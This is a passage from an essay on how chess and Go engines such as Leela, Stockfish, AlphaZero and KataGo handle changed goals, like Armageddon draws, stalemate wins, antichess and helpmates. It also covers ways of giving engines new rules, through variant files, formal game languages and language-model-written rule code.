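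Their repair reintroduced search. If the network scored all five of its best moves above 99%, the program checked them with Stockfish. If Stockfish also scored them above 99%, the program played the one Stockfish ranked highest. A second repair dealt with draws by repetition, which the network could not detect because its input left out earlier positions. The program scored any move that would complete a repetition at 50%. Ruoss and colleagues describe both repairs as workarounds for play against humans and bots, so the rating of 2895 appears to include occasional help from a search engine.

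The same network was rated only 2299 against other bots on Lichess. The researchers suggest this may be because people resign hopeless positions, while bots play on and the network has to finish the game. Other possible explanations they give are that human and bot ratings are not comparable, and that bots punish the network's tactical mistakes more severely.

The network's failure to prefer quicker mates is more simply explained by its training data than by ignorance that checkmate was the point of the game. Stockfish's output included the distance to each mate, but the conversion to percentages discarded that information. The network learned from the converted scores, which did not favour the move that would end the game sooner.

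### Whether a slow win is a fault

In principle, a player with no preference for speed can still finish every won game. The fifty-move rule limits the length of a game, so a player who always moves to a position that is still won under that rule must eventually give checkmate. As the limit approaches, slower moves stop being wins. Such a player can miss a win through delay only if there is an error in the values it gives to moves or in the information used to calculate them. Ruoss and colleagues' network was vulnerable to both kinds of error. Stockfish scores quicker mates higher, which protects it against such errors.

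Leela's endgames show what play without that preference can look like. *Leela (lack of) endgame technique?* (corres and Blass, 2018) is a computer chess forum thread about the engine's odd handling of won positions. In 2020 Oliver Brausch, who wrote the engine OliThink, added a game in which Leela beat Stockfish 11. He considered the game won from move 40, but Leela did not give checkmate until move 192. By move 128 Stockfish's search had found that Leela could force mate in seven. Leela instead promoted a pawn to a rook when it could have had a queen, let Stockfish capture its knight for nothing, and walked its king to the far side of the board. The capture reset the fifty-move counter, and Leela gave mate on the 97th of the 100 half-moves allowed. Brausch had noticed in other games too that Leela gave pieces away until the fifty-move limit was near, then played well and won.

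Later in the thread (OliverBr and MikeGL, 2020), a user called MOBMAT defended the engine, arguing that finding a winning line and finding the shortest one are different tasks, and that nobody in a tournament should care whether a mate takes 10 moves or 30. Another user, carldaman, accepted that a long win counts the same but replied that winning quickly is a matter of efficiency as well as beauty.

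In *On the Road to Perfection?*, Haque, Wei and Müller (2022) applied MOBMAT's standard to endgames with three or four pieces, for which tables of perfect play exist. They counted a move as a mistake only if it changed the result, so a slow winning move was correct. With a strong network and 400 simulations per move, Leela made 714 mistakes in about 20.7 million positions, or one in 29,000. Without search, the same network made one in 435. Leela's technique was close to perfect by this standard, but they judged each move separately. A long series of correct moves can still end in a draw under the fifty-move rule if none of them brings mate closer, and they left open how often that would happen.

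Leela's developers added an output to the network that predicts how many half-moves remain in the game, which lets the search prefer the shorter of two lines with similar expected results. A post in *Leela and the curse of not finishing a won match* describes a cruder solution. Some users let Leela start the game and had Stockfish take over at an agreed point, much as Ruoss and colleagues did with their network.

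MOBMAT's reply is right about Brausch's game, which earned Leela a full point however strange it looked, and about AlphaGo's narrow victories. It does not excuse the games the transformer drew or lost, or a fortress that Stockfish allowed from a winning position, because there the engine got a worse result than it could have. Wins that are slow enough to be risky fall between these cases. Each extra move uses time on the clock and gives an imperfect evaluation another chance to go wrong, so even a player who cares only about the result has some reason to hurry. That reason disappears when the engine's play is reliable enough, and any remaining objection comes from what people want in addition to winning. For example, someone who uses Leela to learn how to win an endgame needs a clear and direct win, which the rules of chess do not require.

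## What happens when the goal changes and the engine is not told

An engine with accurate estimates can still choose the wrong move if a contest's organisers change what counts as winning and nobody updates the engine's numbers. The pieces may still move exactly as before. How much worse the engine plays depends on which part of it the new goal makes wrong, which in the simplest case is one number.

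### When a draw loses

Organisers who need a winner by the end of the day sometimes use an Armageddon game, in which a draw counts as a win for Black. White gets more time in return. FIDE's *Total Chess WCT Regulations* allow White 10 minutes and Black 7.

Suppose that White can choose between two moves, A and B, and knows the chances of each result. The last three columns give the expected score, W + dD, for three values of a draw:

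| Move | Win | Draw | Loss | d = 1/2 | d = 1/3 | d = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.600 | 0.500 | 0.300 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.575 | 0.517 | 0.400 |

An ordinary engine counts a draw as half a point and plays A. In Armageddon a draw is worth nothing to White, so B is right, and an engine that plays A lowers its chance of winning from 40% to 30%. The two moves are equally good when

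0.30 + 0.60d = 0.40 + 0.35d

which gives d = 0.4. Football's scoring of three points for a win and one for a draw (d = 1/3) therefore also favours B. FIDE lists it in the Laws of Chess as an alternative to the usual points.

One leading tournament comes very close to the switching point. According to FIDE's *Magnus Carlsen and Anna Muzychuk triumph at Norway Chess 2025* (2025), a win in one of the event's main games earned 3 points. After a draw the players went on to an Armageddon game, which gave the winner 1½ points and the loser 1. ChessBase India's *Norway Chess 2026 round 1 report* (2026) gives the same scoring for the following year. If a player's chance of winning the Armageddon game is p, a draw in the main game is worth 1 + p/2 points, so

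d = (1 + p/2) / 3

When p is 0.4, d is also 0.4. The right move in the main game therefore depends on the player's chance of winning a faster game that may never take place. Norway Chess' *Breaking Ties* (2025) reports that White won 101 of the tournament's 194 Armageddon games, or 52%. At that rate, d is 0.42 and A is slightly better. Magnus Carlsen won only two of his six Armageddon games in 2025. If a player expected to keep winning at that rate, d would be 0.39 and B would be slightly better.

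Leela predicts W, D and L separately, so its user can correct d without changing anything else. Lc0's *Engine parameters*, the list of settings for the program that runs Leela's networks, includes one called DrawScore. A value of 0 gives ordinary scoring and −1 gives Armageddon scoring. Leela's scale runs from −1 to +1, so DrawScore equals 2d − 1, and the switch from A to B comes at −0.2. The setting applies from White's side, with the sign reversed for Black. This works for Armageddon, where a draw is a full loss for White and a full win for Black, but not for football's scoring, where a draw is worth one third of a win to both players. With DrawScore at −1/3, a draw would be worth one third to White but two thirds to Black, so the search would treat some draws as good for Black when Black should avoid them.

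Stockfish is harder to correct. If an unmodified copy playing White in Armageddon has to choose between repeating moves and playing on in a slightly worse position, it will repeat moves and lose the game. A programmer could prevent this by lowering the value of a draw. But Stockfish calculates its chance of winning from a single score, so with the same number of pieces left, a higher score always means a higher chance of winning. It therefore can't represent the case in the table above, where A has the better ordinary score but B has the better chance of winning.

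### Why changing one number disappointed Leela's developers

Leela's developers added the draw setting in March 2020 and did a test run that trained the engine only on Armageddon games. In a 2023 post about version 0.30, they wrote that the setting had not worked as well as they had hoped. It hardly changed which openings Leela chose. Its Armageddon results also suffered because White has too little chance of beating a strong modern engine from the starting position, although the same rule gives White about an even chance between human grandmasters.

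The way Leela's search divides its visits among moves probably explains part of the weak effect on openings. DrawScore changes Q, a move's average value, but not the other terms that decide which move Leela visits next. One of those is P, the network's probability for the move, which still reflects what was good in ordinary chess. Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 0.95 and move B a probability of 0.05, and under Armageddon scoring A is worth −0.40 on Leela's scale and B is worth −0.20. With the exploration constant c at its default of 1.75, about 71 of the first 100 visits go to A, so Leela still plays A after a short search. B overtakes A only after about 240 visits in total. If White has little chance of winning after either move, the two values will be much closer. With a gap of 0.02, B overtakes A only after about 25,000 visits in total, and later in practice, because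 Leela raises c as visits accumulate.

Version 0.30 added contempt settings, which adjust the probabilities W, D and L to the two players' ratings instead of changing the value of a draw. The estimated chance of a draw is therefore lower against a weaker opponent. For an Armageddon game between people, the developers suggest setting DrawScore to −1, entering the rating difference, and adding 30 to 100 Elo for White's extra time. They warn that the contempt settings do not affect the policy (the probabilities P), so the search should examine at least 10,000 positions. They also think that must-win settings make little sense for engines or for the very best players in slow games, where White seldom wins whatever the settings.

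Even with the right d, the predicted chances may be slightly off. Leela's network learned W, D and L from games in which Black also played to win. In Armageddon, Black will aim for drawn positions, so White's real chance of winning is probably lower than the network predicts. The search corrects some of this by choosing Black's replies with the new draw value. A network trained on Armageddon games, like the one in the developers' test run, could correct the rest.

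### When stalemate wins

DrawScore gives every draw the same value, so it is useless when people decide that one kind of draw should count as a win. Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues note in *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020) that stalemate was a win in shatranj, a medieval ancestor of chess. In England from about 1600 to 1800, a player who stalemated the opponent lost.

White has a king on f6 and a pawn on e7, Black has a king on e8, and it is White's move. White has six legal moves, all with the king. Five abandon the pawn, and Black draws by taking it, which leaves only the two kings. The sixth, king to e6, protects the pawn but stalemates Black, which is also a draw.

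Every move therefore has W = 0, D = 1 and L = 0, and an expected score of d. If stalemate became a win and the other rules stayed the same, king to e6 would win immediately and the other five moves would still draw. Under the old English rule, king to e6 would be the only move that loses. In both cases, an unmodified engine would score all six moves equally and might play any of them. No value of d can fix this, because d applies to bare kings and repeated positions as well as stalemate. Raising it would also encourage the engine to repeat moves in games it could win.

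(In shatranj itself, Black would already have lost, because a player could also win by capturing everything except the enemy king. The example fits a modern variant that Tomašev and colleagues tested, in which stalemate wins and nothing else changes.)

The step that sorts finished positions into results needs correcting. In Stockfish, this step is the test that separates checkmate from stalemate. If a programmer made it return the checkmate score in both cases, even the shallowest search would find king to e6.

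Other parts of the engine would still rely on the old rule. If stalemate counts as a win, a king and a protected pawn nearly always beat a lone king, but a network trained on ordinary chess evaluates many of these endings as draws, and a tablebase built under modern rules stores them as draws. An engine that looks up such an ending may use the stored result and stop searching before it reaches the corrected stalemate test.

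An engine would lose few points to these mistakes over a whole match, since players can rarely force stalemate when they cannot force checkmate. The grandmaster Larry Kaufman used the engine Komodo to test a milder change, in which stalemate earned three quarters of a point. He estimated that it would lower the share of draws in a match at world championship level from 65.6% to 63.4%.

A different rule about final positions would mislead the engine throughout the game. In King of the Hill, a player can also win by moving the king to one of the four central squares. *Source code for chess.variant*, from the free programming library python-chess, keeps the moves of ordinary chess for this variant and adds short tests for the new ending. An ordinary evaluation function lowers a position's score when the king is exposed, as it usually is in the centre. An unmodified engine will therefore keep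 its own king away from the winning squares and score the opponent's king moves toward them as blunders. Its search cannot correct this, because it treats a position in which a king has reached the centre and won as unfinished.

### When players try to lose

In antichess, a player wins by losing every piece. Reversing the sign of all an ordinary chess engine's values would not be enough to adapt it to this game. It would work for a game with the same moves as chess in which the checkmated player wins, at least where the search reaches the end of the game. Both players' preferences would reverse together, so each would still choose what was worst for the other.

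Antichess also changes the legal moves. A player who can capture must do so, and the king can be taken like any other piece. Suppose White opens by moving a pawn to e3, Black moves a pawn to b5, White's bishop takes it, and Black moves a bishop to b7. White's bishop must now take the pawn on d7, because that is White's only capture. An ordinary engine might retreat the bishop instead, which is illegal. python-chess looks for captures first and, if it finds any, lists no other moves. A chess engine would need new rules for listing moves as well as new values, because it cannot plan how to lose its pieces without accounting for forced captures.

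The library also includes two versions of the game that treat stalemate differently. In suicide chess, a player with no legal move wins if they have fewer pieces than their opponent, loses if they have more, and draws if the numbers are equal. In giveaway chess, a player with no legal move always wins. A player stuck with five pieces against three would therefore lose at suicide chess but win at giveaway chess. The code for giveaway chess reuses all of suicide chess's movement rules and replaces only the three short functions that detect a win, a loss and a draw.

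Some chess problems reverse the aim of the game but keep the rules for moving pieces. In a selfmate, White has to force Black to checkmate White within a stated number of moves, and Black tries not to. A program can solve one by giving the value 1 to positions where Black has checkmated White in time and 0 to all others. It still takes the maximum where White moves and the minimum where Black moves, because the players still want opposite things. Because the number of moves is limited, the program doesn't need an evaluation function if it can search every branch to that limit.

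A helpmate needs a different search. Here the two sides cooperate so that White can checkmate Black within the stated number of moves. The ordinary values are adequate, since a checkmate of Black is still the best result for White, but Black is now looking for it too. In the small game tree from the beginning, where move A leads to 3 or −2 and move B to 1 or 0, minimax chose B. If Black is helping, the calculation becomes

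max( max(3, −2), max(1, 0) ) = 3

and A is correct. Stockfish's reversal of the sign at each step up the tree assumes that whatever is good for one player is bad for the other, so a helpmate solver must leave it out. The solver must also give up alpha-beta pruning, which could drop A after seeing the −2 and never reach the 3.

With perfect terminal values and unlimited time, an unmodified engine would therefore still report no checkmate in any helpmate where Black could avoid one.

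The ordinary Laws of Chess raise a similar question about cooperative play. A player whose time runs out normally loses, but FIDE makes the game a draw if the opponent could not give checkmate "by any possible series of legal moves". Suppose Black runs out of time with a king and a pawn on the a-file against White's king and knight. White could not normally hope to win this ending, but wins on time because legal moves could lead to checkmate, with Black's king on a1 and pawn on a2, and White's king on c2 and knight on b3. An arbiter who used an ordinary engine to check whether White could win would get the wrong answer, because its search would have Black avoid the mate.

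### When the aim is off the board

A strong player giving a lesson may be pleased to lose if the pupil finds a good plan. A pupil can learn more from one game than from another that ends in the same checkmate, so no scoring of final positions can capture the aim of teaching. The engine would need information about the pupil as well as the board.

*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) reports that as engines overtook the best human players, games against them became less fun and less instructive. Chess websites weakened the engines, for instance by limiting how deep they searched, so that people could compete with them. But the weakened engines did not play like people of the same strength. The moves of a depth-limited Stockfish were no more typical of weak players than of strong ones. A pupil who beats such an opponent may have learned to punish mistakes that no human would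 make.

*Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024) studied a simpler problem, in which a strong engine and a weak one play on the same team. The weak partner was Maia, an engine trained to imitate human players rated 1100, near the bottom fifth on the website Lichess. In one format, a coin toss before each move decided which partner made it. In the other, called hand and brain, the strong partner named a type of piece and Maia chose a move with it. The opposing team paired the engine Leela with another Maia.

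Leela's ordinary search assumes that strong moves will follow its own. Suppose one move leaves a position worth 0.90 if a strong player continues and 0.30 if a weak one does, while another leaves 0.75 and 0.65. Leela chooses the first. If a coin decides who continues, the averages are 0.60 and 0.70, so the second is better. One of the researchers' agents similarly looked two half-moves past each candidate move, considered the four possible combinations of strong and weak players, and chose the move with the highest average chance of winning. A second agent added a tree search to Maia, so that it planned with the weak partner's habits. The third was a version of Leela trained further on games between mixed teams.

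All three beat Leela's team in both formats. The best took 66% of the points in the coin-toss games and 60% in hand and brain. In ordinary chess, Leela easily beat all of them, and the agent that did best in hand and brain scored less than 1% against it. The researchers also put Maia in the senior role to test whether a weak senior partner was an advantage in itself, and found that it was not.

The result is good evidence that an engine can be much stronger at chess and still be worse at a task built from chess. It is weaker evidence about teaching, because Hamade and colleagues used engines as the weaker partners and measured success by games won. Maia did not improve during a game, whereas a lesson is meant to help the pupil improve. Their agents needed to predict what a weak partner would do next, but a teacher also has to judge what the pupil will be able to do next month.

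### A person who was not told

It may seem unfair to hold any of this against the engine, because pursuing the old goal after an unannounced change is not evidence that a player lacks understanding. People who understand what winning is would do the same. A grandmaster who did not know that a game was Armageddon would also play move A, and might repeat moves for what looked like a useful draw. A modern player sent back to eighteenth-century England would give stalemate to save a lost game, and would lose anyway.

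People don't adapt instantly either, even when they know the rule has changed. Tomašev and colleagues write that the only way to judge a new rule used to be to have many people play it until they had enough experience. A master who hears that stalemate now wins will see king to e6 at once, but may misjudge earlier positions in which that ending is still ten moves away. Stockfish would have much the same trouble if its rules were corrected but it kept its old network.

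Unlike an ordinary engine, a person can notice signs that the goal has changed, such as a clock showing 10 minutes for White and 7 for Black, or an antichess opponent who gives away a queen for nothing, then a rook, and looks pleased. Most people would soon stop and ask what game they were playing. An ordinary engine would capture the queen and raise its score, because its calculation doesn't allow for the score being wrong. It could lose a hundred games like this and play the next one the same way, unless somebody scored those games by the new rule and used them to train it.

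Human players and engines also need different amounts of help to adopt a new aim. A competent human player needs only to be told "a draw loses", "stalemate wins" or "help me to checkmate you". Leela needs a changed setting for the first, and may have to search for a long time before the setting takes effect. It needs new code and probably new training for the second, and a different kind of search for the third. A person could also act on a request to teach a beginner, although many strong players teach badly.

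Part of this difference comes from what information each can receive. A chess engine accepts positions, clock times and settings, so it cannot read a sentence about the rules. A person who could not see, hear or speak to anyone would be no better at discovering that the contest had changed. But a person who learned of the change after the game would normally agree that move A had been a mistake, because they had been trying to win the contest the organisers were actually running. The unmodified engine would still rate A as the better move, because its score is its only measure.

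## How an engine can be given a new goal

An engine that keeps playing for the old goal may only lack a way to receive the new one. People can give some programs a new goal by changing the rules in the code and repeating the training. Other programs read the goal from a text file, and the most recent ones use a language model to turn an English description of a game into rules that a search can use. A program given the right goal in any of these ways can still misjudge the positions that lead to it.

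### Training again from the beginning

Tomašev and colleagues made nine versions of chess, each with one main change to the rules, and trained AlphaZero from scratch on each of them and on classical chess. Eight versions change how the pieces may move. Three restrict the players: no castling, no castling in the first ten moves, and pawns that move only one square at a time. Four give pawns a new move: two squares forward from anywhere ("torpedo"), two squares forward from their second or third rank, a step backward, or a step sideways. Another lets players capture their own pieces. The ninth version keeps every legal move of chess and makes stalemate a win, so it is the only one that changes just the goal.

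All the networks had the same design and training settings. Each trained for a million steps of 4,096 positions, and AlphaZero ran 800 simulations for every move of its practice games. The researchers added noise to the network's move probabilities and chose the first 30 half-moves of each game partly at random, so that AlphaZero would try unfamiliar moves. They had to supply the altered rule, but did not have to work out which endings it affected or how much a pawn was now worth.

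Each trained version then played 10,000 games against itself at one second a move and 1,000 games at one minute a move. White's average score, with a draw counted as half a point, was:

| Rules | One second a move | One minute a move |
|---|---|---|
| Classical chess | 51.8% | 50.8% |
| Stalemate wins | 53.0% | 51.1% |
| Torpedo | 56.8% | 54.0% |

The gap of 1.2 points between the first two rows at one second a move is probably real, given the number of games. At one minute a move the gap is only three points in a thousand games, which could easily be chance. Former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, who studied the games for the project, thought the new stalemate rule had little effect on the opening or middlegame, because the defender could almost always draw in some other way.

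How the games ended is better evidence of whether AlphaZero had learned the new goal than White's score, which measures the advantage of moving first. Of the games with a winner, 37.2% ended in stalemate. Tomašev and colleagues consider this figure inflated, because AlphaZero often gave stalemate when it could have given checkmate. Both were worth +1 in training, so it had no reason to prefer checkmate, which chess players regard as the proper finish.

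They also estimated how much a player trained on classical chess would have to relearn. They drew opening sequences s from the classical network's move probabilities and calculated the average of

log p(s) − log q(s)

where p(s) is the probability that the classical network gives the sequence and q(s) is the probability that another version's network gives it. The result was 2.59 for the version where stalemate wins and 24.23 for the one with sideways pawns. Since e^2.59 is about 13, a typical classical opening is about 13 times less likely under the stalemate network. Under the sideways-pawn network it is about 33 billion times less likely. Two networks trained separately on identical rules would probably differ a little too, so the stalemate rule may not account for all of the 2.59.

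The values of the pieces changed as well. The researchers fitted a simple formula that predicts the result of a game from the difference in the number of each kind of piece, and expressed the values in pawns. In classical chess a rook came out at 5.63 and a knight at 3.05. When stalemate wins, they were worth 4.76 and 2.95. Consider giving up a rook for a knight and two pawns:

classical chess: 3.05 + 2 − 5.63 = −0.58

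stalemate wins: 2.95 + 2 − 4.76 = +0.19

The trade loses material by the first set of values and gains a little by the second. An engine with the new terminal value but the old piece values would not make the trade. The direction of the change in values makes sense, because a single extra pawn wins more endings when stalemate counts as a win. The figures are rough, however, since they come from one-second games, and the rook's value also fell to 5.02 in the version without castling, where the goal had not changed.

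### Two lines in a text file

Fairy-Stockfish is an engine derived from Stockfish that plays many variants of chess. According to Fairy-Stockfish's *Custom Variants*, users can define a game in a text file, which the program loads without anyone having to recompile it. A new game can inherit all the rules of an existing one. gbtami, in *Shaolin King*, used such a file to define a game on the website PyChess in which a stalemated player loses and a pawn that reaches the last rank wins. With the same stalemate setting, the version of chess that Tomašev and colleagues tested takes two lines:

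```
[stalematewins:chess]
stalemateValue = loss
```

The first line names the new game and copies the rules of chess. The second sets the result of a stalemate for the player who has no legal move. Changing that result to "win" would give the old English rule, under which the player who delivered stalemate lost.

Fairy-Stockfish's *Playing strength* rates the engine at master level in most user-defined games that are new to it, without any adaptation. This is the developers' general judgment, and they cite no particular test for it. The code for other pieces and rules slows the engine down, making it more than 100 Elo weaker than Stockfish at ordinary chess.

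A master is still much weaker than the best engines, and better estimates account for much of the difference. In shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, the developers rate Fairy-Stockfish at about 3800 Elo with a trained network and about 2700 with its hand-written evaluation, although both versions have the same rules and goal. With that gap, the weaker version would score on average about one fifth of a point in 100 games against the stronger. Sadler (2025), in *Chess variants! Thousands of 'em!*, explains how to run the engine on several of DeepMind's versions of chess, and loads one network file for torpedo and another for sideways pawns. Fairy-Stockfish switches to a network automatically when the user selects a variant for which the loaded file defines one. A newly invented game has no such network, so the engine starts with the new goal and general-purpose estimates.

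A text file can also change the moves without specifying the goal. Fairy-Max, a much smaller engine by H. G. Muller, reads the movements of the pieces and the starting position from a file. It can play shatranj, the medieval game, but Debian's *FAIRYMAX(6)* warns that the program lacks the rule that a player reduced to a bare king loses, so it may play late endgames poorly. The package includes a separate program, shamax, which has that rule built in and counts stalemating the opponent as a win.

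Fairy-Stockfish's file covers many more ways to end a game, but only if a programmer has written a setting for them. Fairy-Stockfish's *New Variant Cheat Sheet* (2024) recommends breaking an unsupported rule into general parts. For Connect Four, this means one setting for dropping pieces in from the top and another for how many must be in a row. A new way to win, lose or draw may need new code in the function that checks whether the game is over.

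PyChess opened this process to its users in July 2026. They can upload a set of rules and test it privately against Fairy-Stockfish, which helps because a first version may be unbalanced or contain a typing error (gbtami, *Create Your Own Variants*, 2026). Once the site has saved a public game of a variant, the variant's author can no longer change its rules, because a later edit could make the recorded result wrong even though the moves stayed the same.

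### When the new goal is too far away

In *Request for engines with modified stalemate values*, a discussion among engine programmers, Steamhammer asked for programs that could test former world champion Emanuel Lasker's idea that stalemate should be worth more than a draw. Steamhammer proposed three quarters of a point for the player who stalemates the opponent. Álvaro Begué answered that this was trivial. He said his engine had a test like Stockfish's, and he would only need to change its score for stalemate from 0 to about −200, or two pawns.

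Muller replied that this would not be enough, because an engine usually commits to an endgame long before its search can reach the stalemate. He also thought the score for stalemate would be hard to choose. Suppose an engine evaluates a winning position at +4, but the checkmate is still too far away to find. If stalemate scores +5, the engine will give stalemate at the first opportunity and take three quarters of a point instead of a whole one. If stalemate scores only +1, the engine will usually keep its +4, even in a position it cannot win, until its search finds a draw on every other line. Muller proposed changing the evaluation as well, so that it recognises endings where one side can force stalemate.

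If stalemate counts as a full win, its score is easy to choose because the engine loses nothing by taking it early, but a stalemate many moves away is still a problem. Another participant, Ferdy, demonstrated this with Deuterium, an engine that has separate scores for stalemate, repetition, the fifty-move rule and insufficient material. In one test position, Black can force stalemate but has to start by exchanging knights. With stalemate set at five pawns, Deuterium chose the exchange at the first level of its search, then chose other knight moves from level 2 to level 14, where the score was about +2. At level 15 it returned to the exchange and scored it +5. Although the value for stalemate was correct throughout, the engine chose moves by its ordinary estimates until its search reached a stalemate.

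For endgames with few pieces, a program can avoid the problem by looking up the answer. Müller and Haworth, who also rank stalemate between a draw and a checkmate, report that someone known as Aloril computed endgame tables that store the distance to stalemate as well as to mate. An engine with these tables would not have to rely on ones that treat every stalemate as an ordinary draw.

### Games written in a formal language

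Fairy-Stockfish's settings assume something like a chess game. General game playing is a branch of AI research that drops this assumption. Its programs receive the rules of a game shortly before they have to play it, and their programmers do not know in advance which game it will be. Researchers at Stanford University designed the Game Description Language for a competition of this kind that began in 2005. A description lists the players, the starting position, the legal moves, the effect of each move, the conditions that end the game, and what each player then receives, from 0 to 100. For chess it might include these rules:

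```
(<= (goal white 100) (checkmated black))
(<= (goal white 50) (stalemated black))
```

The symbol at the start of each line means "if", so White receives 100 if Black is checkmated and 50 if Black is stalemated. Other rules would define the two conditions and Black's rewards. Changing the 50 to 100 and giving Black 0 for being stalemated makes stalemate a win for White.

Since each player has a separate reward, the language can also express goals that a single draw setting cannot. Football's scoring would give both players about 33 for a draw. In a helpmate, both would receive 100 when White gives checkmate in time. The search would still have to take both rewards into account, because minimax would choose Black's moves to minimise White's reward.

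A program that has just received the rules of a game has no evaluation function for it. The basic form of Monte Carlo tree search suits this situation because it needs only the rewards at the end of the game. If the game's author changes a reward, the averages change too, and no estimates from an older game remain to counteract the change. However, the program plays worse where random moves are a poor guide, as Shannon's random chess player would have been.

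Ludii, a system developed at Maastricht University, describes games in larger building blocks that are closer to the way people explain them. In its description of noughts and crosses, the goal is one line:

```
(end (if (is Line 3) (result Mover Win)))
```

Replacing "Win" with "Loss" reverses the goal, so a player must avoid making three in a row. The board and legal moves stay the same.

### Rules as an input, and rules learned from play

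A trained network can also take the rules as part of its input. Wu's KataGo network receives the position, the size of the second player's bonus, the rule on repeated positions, and whether players may remove their own stones by suicide. Wu varied these rules during training, so one network learned to play under many combinations of them.

Changing the bonus changes the goal without changing the board. Suppose a finished 19×19 game leaves Black with 184 points and White with 177. With a bonus of 7.5, White wins by 184.5 to 184. With a bonus of 6.5, Black wins by 184 to 183.5. AlphaZero would need a new network to evaluate earlier positions correctly with the smaller bonus, but KataGo needs only a different number in its input. This works for the kinds of change Wu anticipated, but KataGo has no input for a game in which the player with fewer points wins.

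DeepMind's MuZero needs even less information about the game. Tomašev and colleagues describe it as an extension of AlphaZero that matched its strength at chess without an exact simulator. When it searches, MuZero uses a network's predictions of what will follow each move instead of the programmed rules. The search does not treat the end of a game specially, so it can continue past a checkmate, and DeepMind trained the network to keep predicting the same result from there.

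MuZero's search contains no list of terminal values. Its network learned to predict results from training games played under the real rules. DeepMind's code reported the result of each game, so the program did not discover for itself what winning was. If organisers made stalemate a win, a programmer could correct a value in Stockfish's search, but MuZero would have to train on new games scored by the new rule. Nobody would have to write that rule in a form MuZero's search could use, as long as something reliably reported who had won.

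### Language models that write the rules

All these methods need someone to express the goal in code, settings or numbers, or to report thousands of results. *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a language model writes the code. The system first records a few complete games played with random moves. The language model receives these records and a plain-language description of the rules, and writes a Python program with functions for the legal moves, the effects of moves, the end of the game and the rewards. Automatic tests compare the program with the recorded games, including the rewards, and send any errors back to the model for correction. When the program passes every test, or the budget for corrections runs out, Monte Carlo tree search uses it to choose moves.

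The language model can also write evaluation functions. The researchers could not test these against the records, because the records don't give the correct value of an unfinished position. They generated several and kept the one that won a tournament, much as the Stockfish team judges its changes by match results.

The researchers tested the system on ten games, including four they had invented so that the model could not have been trained on them. In nine of the ten, the system did at least as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google language model that chose its own moves. *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same arrangement, with one function that returns each player's reward at the end of the game. A search algorithm can use such a program without further training if the language model has written the rules correctly.

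That condition is hard to check. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) studies a small board game with a tiebreak that decides the winner on material when play reaches a limit. The tiebreak settled only 2.5% of random games but about half of the games between competent programs. A language model given a description that omitted the tiebreak could write rules that agreed perfectly with a sample of random games but gave the wrong winner in many games between competent programs.

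Aguilar Martín measured the effect of the incomplete rules by having a program that used them play 4,800 games against one with the correct rules, with the same search on both sides. The program with the incomplete rules scored 40.4%. When both programs had the correct rules, the corresponding score was 49.5%. The incomplete rules agreed with the true ones on at least 98% of the positions the search visited, but the few errors were in positions that decided the game.

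Aguilar Martín estimates the danger of accepting such a program as

danger = c × (1 − r)^N

where c is the loss in average score from the missing rule, r is the chance that a random game triggers the rule, and N is the number of random games in the test. Here c is 0.495 − 0.404 = 0.091. With r at 0.025, a test of 20 games misses the rule about 60% of the time, so the expected loss is about 0.055 points per game. A test of 100 games misses it about 8% of the time, which brings the expected loss down to about 0.007. The formula covers only the risk that the test never shows the rule. It assumes that the language model will correct the program once the rule appears, and in the experiments that was often where the method failed.

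Aguilar Martín gave language models from OpenAI's GPT-5 family more examples, including some chosen to show the tiebreak, but they still did not infer the missing tiebreak rule. They wrote it correctly when the description included it. Stronger models may infer more, but these needed the goal stated before they could code it correctly. In another game, which involved hidden information, a faulty program passed a test of 2,000 random games. Replacing one of those games with a game by a competent player exposed the error.

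### Whether it matters that the goal comes from outside

People gave each of these programs its goal, in the form of a rule, a setting, a reported result or a paragraph of English. That doesn't mean the programs lack an objective, because most human players also get their goal from someone else. Chess players did not choose checkmate, and a professional who enters an Armageddon game accepts a different goal from the organisers.

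The stronger objection is that a program treats the goal it has received as complete. Aguilar Martín's search played for the best result under its own copy of the rules, and losing on the tiebreak did not change that copy. The language model could have corrected the rules from one sentence about the tiebreak, but nothing in the system prompted it to ask.

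## When the programmed rules differ from the rules people play by

The language models in Aguilar Martín's experiments wrote incomplete rules. Even complete and consistent rules in a program can give a different winner from the one the players would name, because people settle the end of a game in ways that the code leaves out. The best-studied example is from Go.

### Dead stones

A game of Go stops when both players pass, usually with some dead stones still on the board. These are stones their owner could not save if play continued, and people rarely bother to capture them. Under the American Go Association's rules (AGA, 1991), the players must try to agree on which stones are dead and remove them before counting. If they cannot agree, they play on. Nihon Ki-in's *The Japanese Rules of Go* (1989) likewise ends the game through "confirmation and agreement by the two players".

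A Go program that plays millions of games against itself needs a way to end and score each game without discussion. Programmers usually use the Tromp-Taylor rules, ten short rules that Tromp and Taylor set out in *The game of Go*. Two passes in a row end the game. Players get one point for each of their stones on the board, and one for each empty point from which a path of empty points leads to their own colour but not to the other.

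Here is a finished game on a 5×5 board, with no bonus for the second player. B is a Black stone, W is a White stone and a dot is an empty point:

```
.  B  W  .  .
.  B  W  .  .
.  B  W  .  B
.  B  W  .  .
.  B  W  .  .
```

The Black stone on the right is dead, because White can capture it however Black resists. The winner depends on whether anyone removes it:

| How the game ends | Black | White |
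|---|---|---|
| The players agree that the stone is dead and remove it | 10 | 15 |
| Tromp-Taylor rules, with the board as it stands | 11 | 5 |
| Tromp-Taylor rules, after White captures the stone | 10 | 15 |

In the middle row, Black gains only one point from the dead stone, but White loses ten. White loses the point under the stone and the nine empty points on the right, which count for neither player because each now has a path to both a Black stone and a White one.

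White can avoid this by playing on the three points next to the stone. Under the Tromp-Taylor rules these moves don't change White's score, because a White stone in White's area is worth the same as an empty point there, so a program can capture every dead stone without changing the result. David Wu, who wrote KataGo, gives this as the critical reason for training Go networks with this kind of scoring (posting as lightvector in *Good territory scoring rules for training computers?*). Japanese scoring counts empty points and prisoners but not stones on the board. If Black passed each time, the same three moves would lower White's score by three points, so players under those rules have a good reason to agree that the stone is dead instead of capturing it.

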